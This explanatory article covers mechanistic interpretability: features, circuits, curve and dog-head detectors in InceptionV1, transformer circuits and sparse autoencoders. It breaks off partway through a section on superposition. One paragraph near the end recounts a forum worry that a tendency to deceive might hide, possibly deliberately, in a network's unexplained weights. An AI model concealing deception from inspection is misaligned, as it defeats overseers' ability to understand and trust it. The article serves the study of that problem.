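# Features and circuits in neural networks: how the parts of a representation connect into computation

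## What are features and circuits?

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a photograph. A circuit is a group of features together with the connections through which the network computes some of them from others. Both terms are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network arrives at its outputs by analyzing its internal parts. This needs explaining because engineers write only the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The steps that the trained network goes through aren't written in any code. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces attempts to recover those steps back several decades.

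The present vocabulary comes from a single essay, *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described what they had seen after thousands of hours of studying individual neurons. They worked mostly on InceptionV1, a network of around 10,000 neurons that sorts photographs into categories. Distill, the online journal that published the essay, thought a group effort could manage that number. The plan was to go through the neurons one at a time and work out what each did and how it connected to the others.

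### Neurons, weights and activations

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. In InceptionV1 the function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 3 and −4, and a bias of 1, the total is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the activation is 3. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls to −1 and the activation is 0.

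A layer is a set of neurons that compute in parallel, usually from the previous layer's activations. A layer's activations form a vector (a list of numbers), and the weights between two layers form a matrix (a table of numbers). Without the ReLU, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything that one layer couldn't.

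Training fixes a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change from input to input. Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

A vision network applies the same neuron at every position in the image, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, often 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Activity in the earlier neuron at a given position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

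### Features and directions

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, so each image produces one number. In the networks they studied, features correspond to directions, and a direction is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. The feature's value is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. If a layer of two neurons has activations (3, 1), the direction (1, 1) gives 4 and the direction (1, −1) gives 2. The direction (1, 0) gives 3, which is the first neuron's activation. A single neuron is therefore also a direction, and most of the features they discuss are single neurons.

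It makes sense to look at neurons first because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from all the other directions in the layer. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that features in such a layer can line up with neurons but need not.

The 2020 definition is loose, and researchers have since tried to tighten it. If any function of the input is a feature, then a "car or cat" detector is as good a feature as a car detector, which Olah himself found unsatisfactory. Restricting the word to properties that people can name would rule out anything a network has learned that humans have no concept for. Olah leaned towards calling features the independent units into which a representation can be split, and also suggested they might be whatever a network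 would give its own neuron if it had enough neurons. Bereska and Gavves similarly define a feature as a unit that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues require evidence that changing a feature changes the behaviour associated with it, and they leave open whether a feature has to be a straight direction.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers now call features: neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. One reply in the forum discussion *What is a circuit?* recommends using "feature" for the property of the input and "latent" for the network's internal representation of it, but few papers make this distinction. Most methods still treat a feature as roughly a direction, and the definition of a circuit depends on this.

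### Circuits and the weight of an edge

*Zoom In* defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, meaning some of its nodes and the edges that join them. Each node is a neuron or a direction, and a weighted edge joins any two nodes in adjacent layers. Olah and colleagues often worked with circuits of fewer than a dozen features, but the definition doesn't limit their size.

When both nodes are neurons, the edge weight is just the weight that training put there. When they are directions, the formula is

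n₁ W n₂ᵀ

where n₁ is the direction in the earlier layer, n₂ is the direction in the later one, and W is the matrix of weights between the layers, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving neuron. The ᵀ only turns n₂ on its side so that the multiplication works. In words: send one unit of the earlier feature through the weights, then measure how much of the later feature comes out.

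Take an earlier layer with neurons A and B and a later layer with neurons C and D, connected like this:

| | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 3 | 1 |
| from B | 1 | 3 |

Let n₁ be the sum direction (1, 1). Multiplying it by W gives (3 + 1, 1 + 3) = (4, 4). If n₂ is also the sum direction, the result is 4 + 4 = 8. If n₂ is the difference direction (1, −1), the result is 4 − 4 = 0. Longer vectors give bigger answers, so for a fair comparison each direction should have length 1, which here means dividing each result by 2. Doing this for all four pairs gives a second table:

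| | to sum | to difference |
|---|---|---|
| from sum | 4 | 0 |
| from difference | 0 | 2 |

The same weights can be drawn as two circuits. With neurons as the nodes, the circuit has four edges, and each input affects both outputs. Using the sums and differences of the neurons as nodes leaves only two edges, and the two features don't interact. Both circuits describe the arithmetic correctly, so somebody has to choose the nodes before there is a circuit to study.

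The formula also leaves out the effect of the later layer's ReLU. Suppose A is at 1, B is at 0, and C and D each have a bias of −2. The totals at C and D are then 1 and −1 before the ReLU, and 1 and 0 after it. The difference between them falls from 2 to 1, so the edge weight overstates the effect by a factor of two. Olah and colleagues accepted a similar approximation for the many connections in InceptionV1 that run through a narrow intermediate layer. They multiplied the weights on either side of that layer together, and noted that this ignores one ReLU.

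### The parts of a transformer

Much of the later work deals with transformers, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector's path through the network the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, which works as a running total. Every later part of the network reads from the stream through a matrix and adds its output back in. These parts are either attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix. People usually call the numbers in the middle of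 an MLP layer the transformer's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

This design lets a circuit directly connect parts that are many layers apart, because whatever one layer writes stays in the residual stream until another layer removes it. The rule about adjacent layers therefore no longer makes much sense. The stream also has no neurons to inspect and no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate it and adjust every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior. The stream also has to carry the results of far more neurons than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, there have already been 100 neurons for every dimension.

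Partly for these reasons, researchers now use the word "circuit" more broadly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that they first defined circuits as connections between features and later extended the term to connections between whole components such as attention heads. The standard example of the wider sense is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers built only from attention layers. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. One head records in each token's stream which token came before it, so the stream at C records that C followed B. A second head, working at the latest B, attends to C because of that record and raises the score of C as the next token. The nodes of this circuit are the two attention heads, and researchers can describe it without identifying the features that pass between them. This makes such circuits easier to find but leaves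 part of the computation unexplained.

### Three claims and a microscope

Olah and colleagues built *Zoom In* around three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be rigorously studied and understood. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied and understood. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

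Olah and colleagues borrow the format from biology, where Theodor Schwann set out three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. The third, that cells form somewhat as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues take this history as a reason to state a strong version of an idea even at the risk of error.

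The essay's title comes from the same comparison. The microscope let biologists see animals and plants in more detail, but it also revealed cells, and studying them became a new science. Olah and colleagues suggest that interpretability might be near a similar, more modest turning point. Most researchers at the time wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed setting that goal aside for a while and seriously investigating single neurons, and even single weights. As evidence that this is worthwhile, they present a handful of circuits in which they could read an algorithm from the weights, including one that detects curves and one that recognises dog heads.

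The claims about features and circuits are meant both as empirical claims about networks and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them, which makes them harder to refute. "Features are the fundamental units" might be false of real networks and still be good advice, if describing networks that way lets people predict what they will do. It might also be true but useless, if the features were too many or too strange for anyone to follow.

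The essay sets a clear standard for individual circuits, at least. Somebody who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit the weights. A closely related and very common test is ablation, which means removing a part of the network, or replacing its activation with another value, to see how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on a different input. Barez and colleagues distinguish two questions that such tests can answer. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit. Statements about circuits can be tested rigorously, but, as Olah and colleagues admit, they cover far less than statements about what the model does.

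Universality had the least support. "Zoom In" called its own evidence anecdotal, since it rested on a couple of low-level visual features that had turned up in several different vision networks. The paper held that circuits research could continue without universality but would become a different kind of work, just as biologists would probably study a few important species and ignore the rest if every animal species had cells with entirely different contents. By 2026 the evidence was mixed. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for a weak form, in which different models arrive at similar algorithms. They find less for the strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge, because the similarity measures used to support it have proved fragile.

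### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes the claim about features harder to work with. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite this neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

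A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is hard to describe, but it causes a bigger problem for understanding circuits. Suppose it connects with a weight of +2 to a later neuron that responds to both pets and traffic. The weight might be there so that cats count as evidence of pets, so that cars count as evidence of traffic, or for both reasons. It also makes cats count as evidence of traffic, which presumably doesn't help the network and may be corrected by other weights. Because the same weight applies to every pairing, inspecting it more closely won't separate them. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are in effect 25 connections, and no one can consider them individually.

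They attributed the problem to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, and saw two possible solutions. One was to train networks that have no polysemantic neurons. The other was to "unfold" an existing network into a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known tool for the unfolding is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network, separate from the one under study, that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is called a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the idea as

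x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the layer's activation vector on some input, each d is a direction of length 1, each f measures how active that direction is on this input, and b is a constant vector. The directions stay fixed after training, and the f's change from input to input. On any one input, nearly all of the f's should be zero.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes the f's from the activations:

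f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

The decoder puts the activations back together, x̂ = b + W_d f, where the columns of the matrix W_d are the dictionary directions. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small, on average, over a huge number of activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The right-hand term, known as the L1 penalty, penalizes feature activity, and the constant λ sets the strength of that penalty.

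A layer with two neurons shows the effect of the penalty on feature strengths. Suppose the activations are (2, 2) and the SAE's dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The SAE could use the first two directions at strength 2 each, for a total penalty of 4, or the diagonal alone at strength 2.83, for a penalty of 2.83. Both options reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, so the loss is lower with the diagonal. If the two neurons often fire together, training will tend to produce a feature for "both at once".

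Each direction must have length 1 because otherwise the SAE could reduce its penalty by halving every f and doubling every d, without becoming any sparser. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty than adding up their strengths, as the L1 penalty does, but Barez and colleagues explain that the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. A drawback of the L1 penalty is that it pushes activations down even when a feature is clearly present.

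Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 is impossible in general, and it can work here only because almost all of the 4,096 are zero at any moment. More powerful methods for finding such a sparse solution already existed, but they chose the simple encoder partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features that are recoverable from the activations in principle but that the transformer itself cannot access.

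### The parts and the whole

A difficulty with the whole approach is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without reference to the next layer. Its loss measures how well the features reconstruct the activations with only a few active at a time, not whether the rest of the network uses them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this and treated the downstream effects as a later check. They took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

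Olah describes the same difficulty in ordinary programming. A reader cannot understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent, but that depends on how the rest of the program uses them. Similarly, a weight's meaning depends on the features it connects, so a circuit can be no clearer than the units that serve as its nodes. But a feature's meaning also depends on what the network does with it, which is what the circuit is supposed to reveal.

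A circuit graph can use either neurons or learned features as its nodes, and both choices have drawbacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, compares them. Neurons come with the architecture but may be polysemantic. Learned features may mean more, but they depend on how the dictionary was trained, so a graph of them is a hypothesis about the computation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), such features also do not give a unique decomposition of a model's activity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that recovering a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it.

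The layer with neurons A and B is a small example of this circularity. If A and B rarely fire together, an SAE trained on their activations would probably return A and B themselves as the features, giving a circuit with four edges. The weights to the next layer instead suggest using the sum and difference of A and B as the features, which gives only two edges. Which description is better depends on whether later layers read C and D separately or read their sum and difference, and finding that out requires choosing directions in those layers too.

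## What did the first circuits found in a vision network show?

The researchers who studied the circuits in InceptionV1 mostly used single neurons as nodes, and the neurons they studied most closely detect curves. Olah and colleagues found curves useful because they fall between simple features like edges and complex ones like ears or faces. Hardly anyone doubts that vision networks contain edge detectors, but in 2020 many researchers doubted that any neuron really detects an ear or a face. They suspected that such neurons respond to a texture, or to something else that often appears alongside the object. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and anyone can draw as many test images of them as they like.

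### The curve detectors and their weights

The ten curve detectors are in a layer called mixed3b, the last of the five early layers. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most to a different orientation, one to arcs that bulge upwards, another to arcs that bulge to the right, and so on around the circle. Olah and colleagues call such a set a family. The neurons also respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. The team never settled on an explanation for the effect of the short lines.

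The layer before, mixed3a, has simpler curve detectors with messier responses. They respond to a curve in their own orientation and also, weakly, to the same curve turned upside down. The later detectors don't respond to the upside-down curve. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5-by-5 grid of weights that connects an early detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative.

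Here is an invented grid with the same pattern, for two neurons that both respond to an arch (∩):

| | far left | left | centre | right | far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top row | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| second row | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| third row | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| fourth row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each weight multiplies the early detector's activation at that position. Suppose the image contains a large arch, and the early detector responds at strength 1 in five places along it: the three middle cells of the top row and the two outer cells of the second row. The total is 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. If the arch moves down by one row, the total is −1 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = −3, and the ReLU turns that into 0. So the later neuron responds when small pieces of curve line up into a bigger curve in the right place. (The network applies the same neuron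 at every position, so the copy one row lower would pick up the arch that moved.)

The two ends of an arch lean in opposite directions, so an early detector with a slightly tilted orientation matches one end better than the other. Olah and colleagues found that the detector's positive weights are often stronger on the side it matches better.

Early detectors for the opposite orientation, a cup (∪), have negative weights all along the arc. Suppose the bottom of a cup touches the centre of the top row, where the weight from the arch detector is 3 and the weight from the cup detector is −3. The cup detector responds at 1, and the arch detector, which responds weakly to upside-down arches, responds at 0.3. Together they contribute 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, so the later neuron stays at zero. Without the inhibition, the contribution would be 0.9. A straight line that excites both detectors equally would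 add nothing. This inhibition would explain why the later detectors have cleaner responses than the early ones.

The weights also rotate with the curve's orientation. The grid for a detector of curves that bulge to the right has roughly the same pattern as the grid above, turned by 90 degrees. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this kind of symmetry equivariant. The symmetry saves a great deal of work, since anyone who understands one detector in the family more or less understands the other nine. A circuit in a language model may offer no such shortcut, because text has no obvious counterpart to rotation.

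### Seven arguments that a neuron detects curves

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, and they intended the list as a general toolkit for checking features. Four of the arguments depend only on when the neuron fires:

1. **Feature visualization.** An optimizer adjusts an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result is a curve. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so curves cause the firing and don't merely accompany the cause.
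2. **Dataset examples.** The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately contain flatter or slightly tilted curves.
3. **Synthetic examples.** The neuron responds to drawn curves near its own orientation, across different curvatures and backgrounds, and does not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. **Joint tuning.** When a photograph that excites one detector rotates, that detector gradually stops firing and the next one in the family starts. Together they cover all 360 degrees.

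The last three depend on circuits:

5. **How the network builds the feature.** The weights into the neuron amount to a way of detecting curves, as in the grid above. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights.
6. **How later neurons use it.** The neurons that rely on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and their weights from the curve detectors make sense for those shapes.
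7. **Reimplementation by hand.** Someone who understands the algorithm can set all the weights without training and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

The first four methods cover only the images that somebody thinks to try, while the weights cover every image, because whatever makes the neuron fire has to reach it through them. But the circuit arguments depend on the first four methods, since a weight from an early curve detector is evidence about curves only if the early neuron really detects curves, and the evidence for that comes largely from those methods. The circuit arguments still make a mistaken label much less likely to go unnoticed, because the label would also have to fit the neurons that feed into this one and the neurons it feeds into.

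In a stricter test of one of the neurons, a researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron. Strong activations nearly always went with curves, but the neuron fires weakly far more often. When the team weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the total. The team attributed most of the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller had missed, and some of the images did turn out to contain such curves. A strong activation is thus much better evidence of a curve than a weak one. Olah and colleagues accepted that the neurons might also respond to some other stimulus that is rare or has a weak effect.

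### A curve detector written by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues carried out the seventh test in full in *Curve Circuits* (2021). According to Olah (2020) in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, they wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The result has about 50,000 parameters.

The construction follows the algorithm the researchers had found in InceptionV1. It starts with Gabor filters, small striped patterns of weights that respond to short edges at a particular angle. These combine into short line fragments, then into longer lines and small curves, and finally into curve detectors. Every stage uses the method in the grid above, with positive weights wherever a simpler shape would lie along the larger one. Because the neurons at each stage are mostly rotated copies of each other, a short program can generate many weights from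 a few patterns.

Cammarata and colleagues tested the handwritten neurons and InceptionV1's learned ones on the same drawn curves, and the two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. The match is weaker on real photographs, because the handwritten version handles varied colours and textures less well. The experiment shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves and that a person understood it well enough to write it by hand, but it can't show that InceptionV1 does nothing else. The small weights that nobody could explain may help make the original more robust.

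### High-low frequency detectors and dog heads

Nobody on the team had expected high-low frequency detectors, so they are less likely than curve detectors to have been found because people went looking for them. These neurons respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Photographs often have a sharp subject in front of a blurred background, and Olah and colleagues think the network uses this contrast as one of several clues to where an object ends. Like curve detectors, they form a family with different orientations, and the seven arguments for curve detectors apply to them with small changes.

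The weights of these neurons are also simple. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) broke down the incoming weights of six of the neurons into a few shared patterns. Two patterns, one for fine detail and one for smoothness, explained much of the wiring. The neurons differ mainly in how the two patterns are arranged.

Both of these circuits deal with simple shapes and textures near the start of the network. A third circuit spans four layers and recognizes dog heads. ImageNet, the collection of photographs that InceptionV1 learned to classify, contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many neurons for them. The circuit has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the neurons in one pathway inhibit those in the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. The pathways then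 merge into neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

Position also matters in this circuit. A neuron for a right-facing head joined to a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways merge, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads spread out from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place either way.

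Mutual inhibition makes the circuit behave somewhat like the logical operation XOR ("one or the other but not both"). For example, the evidence for each direction could have a weight of +1 into its own pathway and −1 into the other. A left-facing head at strength 1 would then produce 1 in the left pathway and 0 in the right, for a total of 1 after the merge. Equally strong evidence for both directions would produce 1 − 1 = 0 in each pathway, and therefore 0 in the merged neuron. The real circuit is less tidy because parts of the head also influence the later neurons more directly.

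Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced anything so orderly, because a network could recognize most dogs by checking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. To test their account, they removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, and Olah reports that the network then misclassified animals facing right. This confirms that the neuron matters for right-facing animals. It is weaker evidence for inhibition between the pathways, since removing the neuron would cause the same errors even if the pathways did not interact.

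### Motifs

InceptionV1 also merges two cases into one neuron elsewhere. In the second layer, some neurons respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark. They do this by combining pairs of Gabor filters with light and dark swapped, much as the dog-head neurons combine left and right. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases" and class it as a motif, a term from systems biology for a small arrangement that recurs across a large network, such as a network of genes that regulate one another. Their other two motifs are equivariance and superposition. They saw superposition when a car feature spread out over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

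They thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because an explanation of one motif applies wherever it occurs. But motifs are difficult to find systematically. Olah pointed out that biologists search for them in graphs with very few connections. Neural network layers connect a great many pairs of neurons, most of them weakly, and it wasn't clear how to apply the biologists' methods to them. People found the first motifs by noticing the same pattern several times.

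### Weights that skip a layer, and weights left out

The grids of curve weights are not quite what training stored. They are products of the weights on either side of a narrow intermediate layer, or bottleneck. Voss and colleagues call such products expanded weights. They prefer to skip the bottleneck neurons, which are often polysemantic because so much information passes through so few of them, and which therefore make poor nodes for a circuit. (Work on transformers uses similar products under the name "virtual weights".)

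Ignoring the ReLU in between often does little harm, but Voss and colleagues describe a case in which the method fails completely. Boundary detectors respond to a change between fine detail and smoothness in either direction, and they get their input from high-low frequency detectors that each respond to one direction. Let L and R be the amounts of fine detail on the left and the right. A simple version of the circuit is

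H₁ = ReLU(L − R), H₂ = ReLU(R − L), boundary = H₁ + H₂

With L = 3 and R = 0, H₁ is 3, H₂ is 0, and the boundary detector's activation is 3. The expanded weight from L to the boundary detector is the sum of the products of the weights along both routes, (+1)(1) + (−1)(1) = 0. The expanded weight from R is also 0. The detector depends entirely on fine detail, but the expanded weights make it look as if fine detail has no effect.

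One remedy is to measure the effect on a single image, where each ReLU is either on or off. In the example, H₁ is on and H₂ is off, so a small increase in L raises the output by the same amount. This result holds only for that image and others that turn on the same ReLUs.

Voss and colleagues usually looked at the largest weights, and admitted that they didn't know how much the many small ones mattered. Olah and colleagues had similarly described a car detector as a combination of windows, wheels and car body, ignoring every other connection into the neuron. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies that choice and how much of the neuron's behaviour survives it.

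Their method scores each kernel (the grid of weights between two neurons) by its estimated effect on a chosen neuron, deletes the lowest-scoring kernels, and compares the neuron's activations before and after on 2,000 images. For one neuron in the third layer of AlexNet, an older vision network, they cut 12,864 kernels down to 13, and the activations still correlated highly with the originals. The smaller circuit responds mainly to a magenta dot on the right of its field of view, although the image that most excites the full neuron suggests something more complicated.

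This supports the case for small circuits, with two reservations. Neurons varied a lot, and some lost their behaviour quickly as pruning went on. A high correlation over 2,000 ordinary images is also compatible with large errors on rare ones. Where pruning works, researchers can use it to test a circuit diagram that they would otherwise have to accept on appearance. Hamblin and colleagues applied it to an AlexNet neuron that detects concentric circles, and found that arcs at different angles excite the neuron through sets of kernels that overlap by less than 10%. Arcs of different sizes at the same angle share a circuit. These findings fit the idea that networks assemble circles from curves.

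### Do the same features form in other networks?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues based their case for universality on curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which they found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four networks with quite different designs. They also found these detectors in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, but they had not compared the networks systematically.

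Even a systematic comparison of activations would leave some doubt about whether two networks had learned the same feature. A detector of fur texture in one network and a detector of dog bodies in another would have highly correlated activations because both respond to dogs, though they are different features. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted a stricter demonstration, in which researchers would identify matching features across several layers of several networks and then show that the weights between those features have the same structure in each network.

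Later work has done more to extend the findings to other networks than to meet this standard. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them by attention. Each detector responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. It's striking that the family appears in such a different architecture, but the match is in what the detectors respond to. A transformer has no 5-by-5 grids of weights between its features, so the same arc of weights can't be looked for there. The detectors are also sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. In a blind comparison, human raters found such features easier to interpret than the transformer's neurons at every layer.

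### Different atoms for the same curves

If dictionary features are the right units in another network, neurons might not have been the best units in InceptionV1 either. The ten curve detectors leave gaps, two of them large, at orientations where none responds strongly. The original team knew this and thought "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, helped fill the gaps.

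In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers. Some of the resulting features closely match the known curve neurons. Others respond to curves that no single neuron detects. These extra detectors already existed as combinations of neurons, so researchers who inspected neurons one at a time could not see them.

Gorton also found that the SAE split one of the double curve neurons mainly into three features: one for each of the two curves, and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the single curve features grew. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features an SAE finds depend partly on a setting the researcher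 picks.

Gorton's claims are about features and do not extend to the weights between them, but an edge is defined by the nodes it connects, so changing the nodes changes the edges too. Suppose a double curve neuron has a weight of +2 to a later neuron that detects spirals. If the nodes are neurons, that is one edge, and both curves appear to count equally as evidence of a spiral. If the nodes are SAE features, each curve has its own edge, and its weight also includes the contributions of all the other neurons that help to represent that curve. One curve might excite the spiral detector while the other has almost no effect.

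The dictionary also depends on which part of the layer the SAE is trained on. InceptionV1 divides mixed3b into parallel branches, and Gorton first trained only on the branch with 5-by-5 grids, expecting each feature to stay within a single branch. A later SAE trained on all the branches showed many features spread across several. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch. Gorton presented the work as a very early report based on examples, so it doesn't establish how common such hidden features are.

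Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that SAE features are also the wrong units for curves. Orientation changes continuously, so they expect a network to represent it as a loop that the activations move around as a curve turns. Ten neurons divide the loop into ten coarse pieces, and an SAE divides it into more, finer pieces. Their method looks for blocks of directions that activate together. A single block stayed active for every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop.

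Fel and colleagues then broke the block's activity into waves. The first wave consists of cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the curve's orientation, and accounts for 59% of the variation. The second (cos 2θ and sin 2θ) accounts for 18%, and the third (cos 3θ and sin 3θ) for 12%. The second wave repeats every 180 degrees, so it is the same for an arch and a cup. They use this to explain why some curve detectors also respond to upside-down curves.

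Adding cosine waves shows how separate detectors could come from a single loop. The sum cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 at 0 degrees, 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 at 90 degrees, and −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 at 180 degrees. A ReLU then leaves mainly a peak around 0 degrees, like the response of a curve detector. Shifting the waves moves the peak to another orientation.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of curve features comes from the SAE, not the network. The loop is certainly a more compact description of what the family represents, but it's less clear that it is the better node for a circuit. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, and the next layer has separate weights from each one, so the ten curve neurons do have a role in the computation. A method designed to find blocks will also tend to find them, just as an SAE will tend to find single directions.

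### The agenda and the early doubts

In 2020, researchers did not agree on how to judge an explanation of a neural network. Some wanted benchmarks to score interpretability methods, and others wanted studies of whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, and making claims about it that an experiment could prove wrong. They hoped that with enough effort people could break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into such claims about small circuits.

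Olah said that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network in full. He estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80% coverage of the early layers. The curve family took them months instead of the week they had expected, though they said the basic function of a family is usually clear at a glance. Scale was a further obstacle, since the handwritten curve circuit had 50,000 parameters and a language model has billions.

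Some readers who discussed the essay online doubted that understanding small parts would lead to understanding the whole network. One brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. It is easy to work out what a single cell will do next, but there is no obvious way to predict the grid a million steps later without running it. Others replied that a trained network differs from a random grid because it has learned from the real world, which is full of stable, repeating structure such as trees and cars. They added that the Game of Life also has stable patterns, and that people who know them can predict much more. The dog-head circuit gives this reply some support, since it has an intelligible structure across four layers, but explaining the behaviour of a whole model would take much more.

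Another reader worried that researchers might explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% contained something dangerous, such as a tendency to deceive. Someone replied that anything so important would be unlikely to end up in the unexplained part by chance, and would probably have to be hidden there deliberately. A sceptic answered that networks may implement some important computations in ways that are hard to untangle, even when nothing is deliberately hidden. One possible test that came out of the discussion was to rebuild the network using only the parts that people understand and measure how much performance it loses. A large loss would count against the claim that they had understood the network.

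## Why do some neurons respond to unrelated things?

The curve and dog-head circuits were readable because each neuron in them has roughly one meaning. Many other neurons in InceptionV1 seemed to have several, and in the last layer almost none made sense. From 2020 the usual explanation was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped propose that explanation, re-examined a neuron and a circuit from the 2020 essay and argued that the explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. The theory also draws on evidence from a small artificial network from 2022, which his argument does not undermine.

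### The evidence from 2020

The best-known example is neuron 4e:55, number 55 in a late layer called mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered and rejected the idea that it detects some visual property cats and cars share, because its feature visualizations showed whiskers, furry legs and car fronts as separate things.

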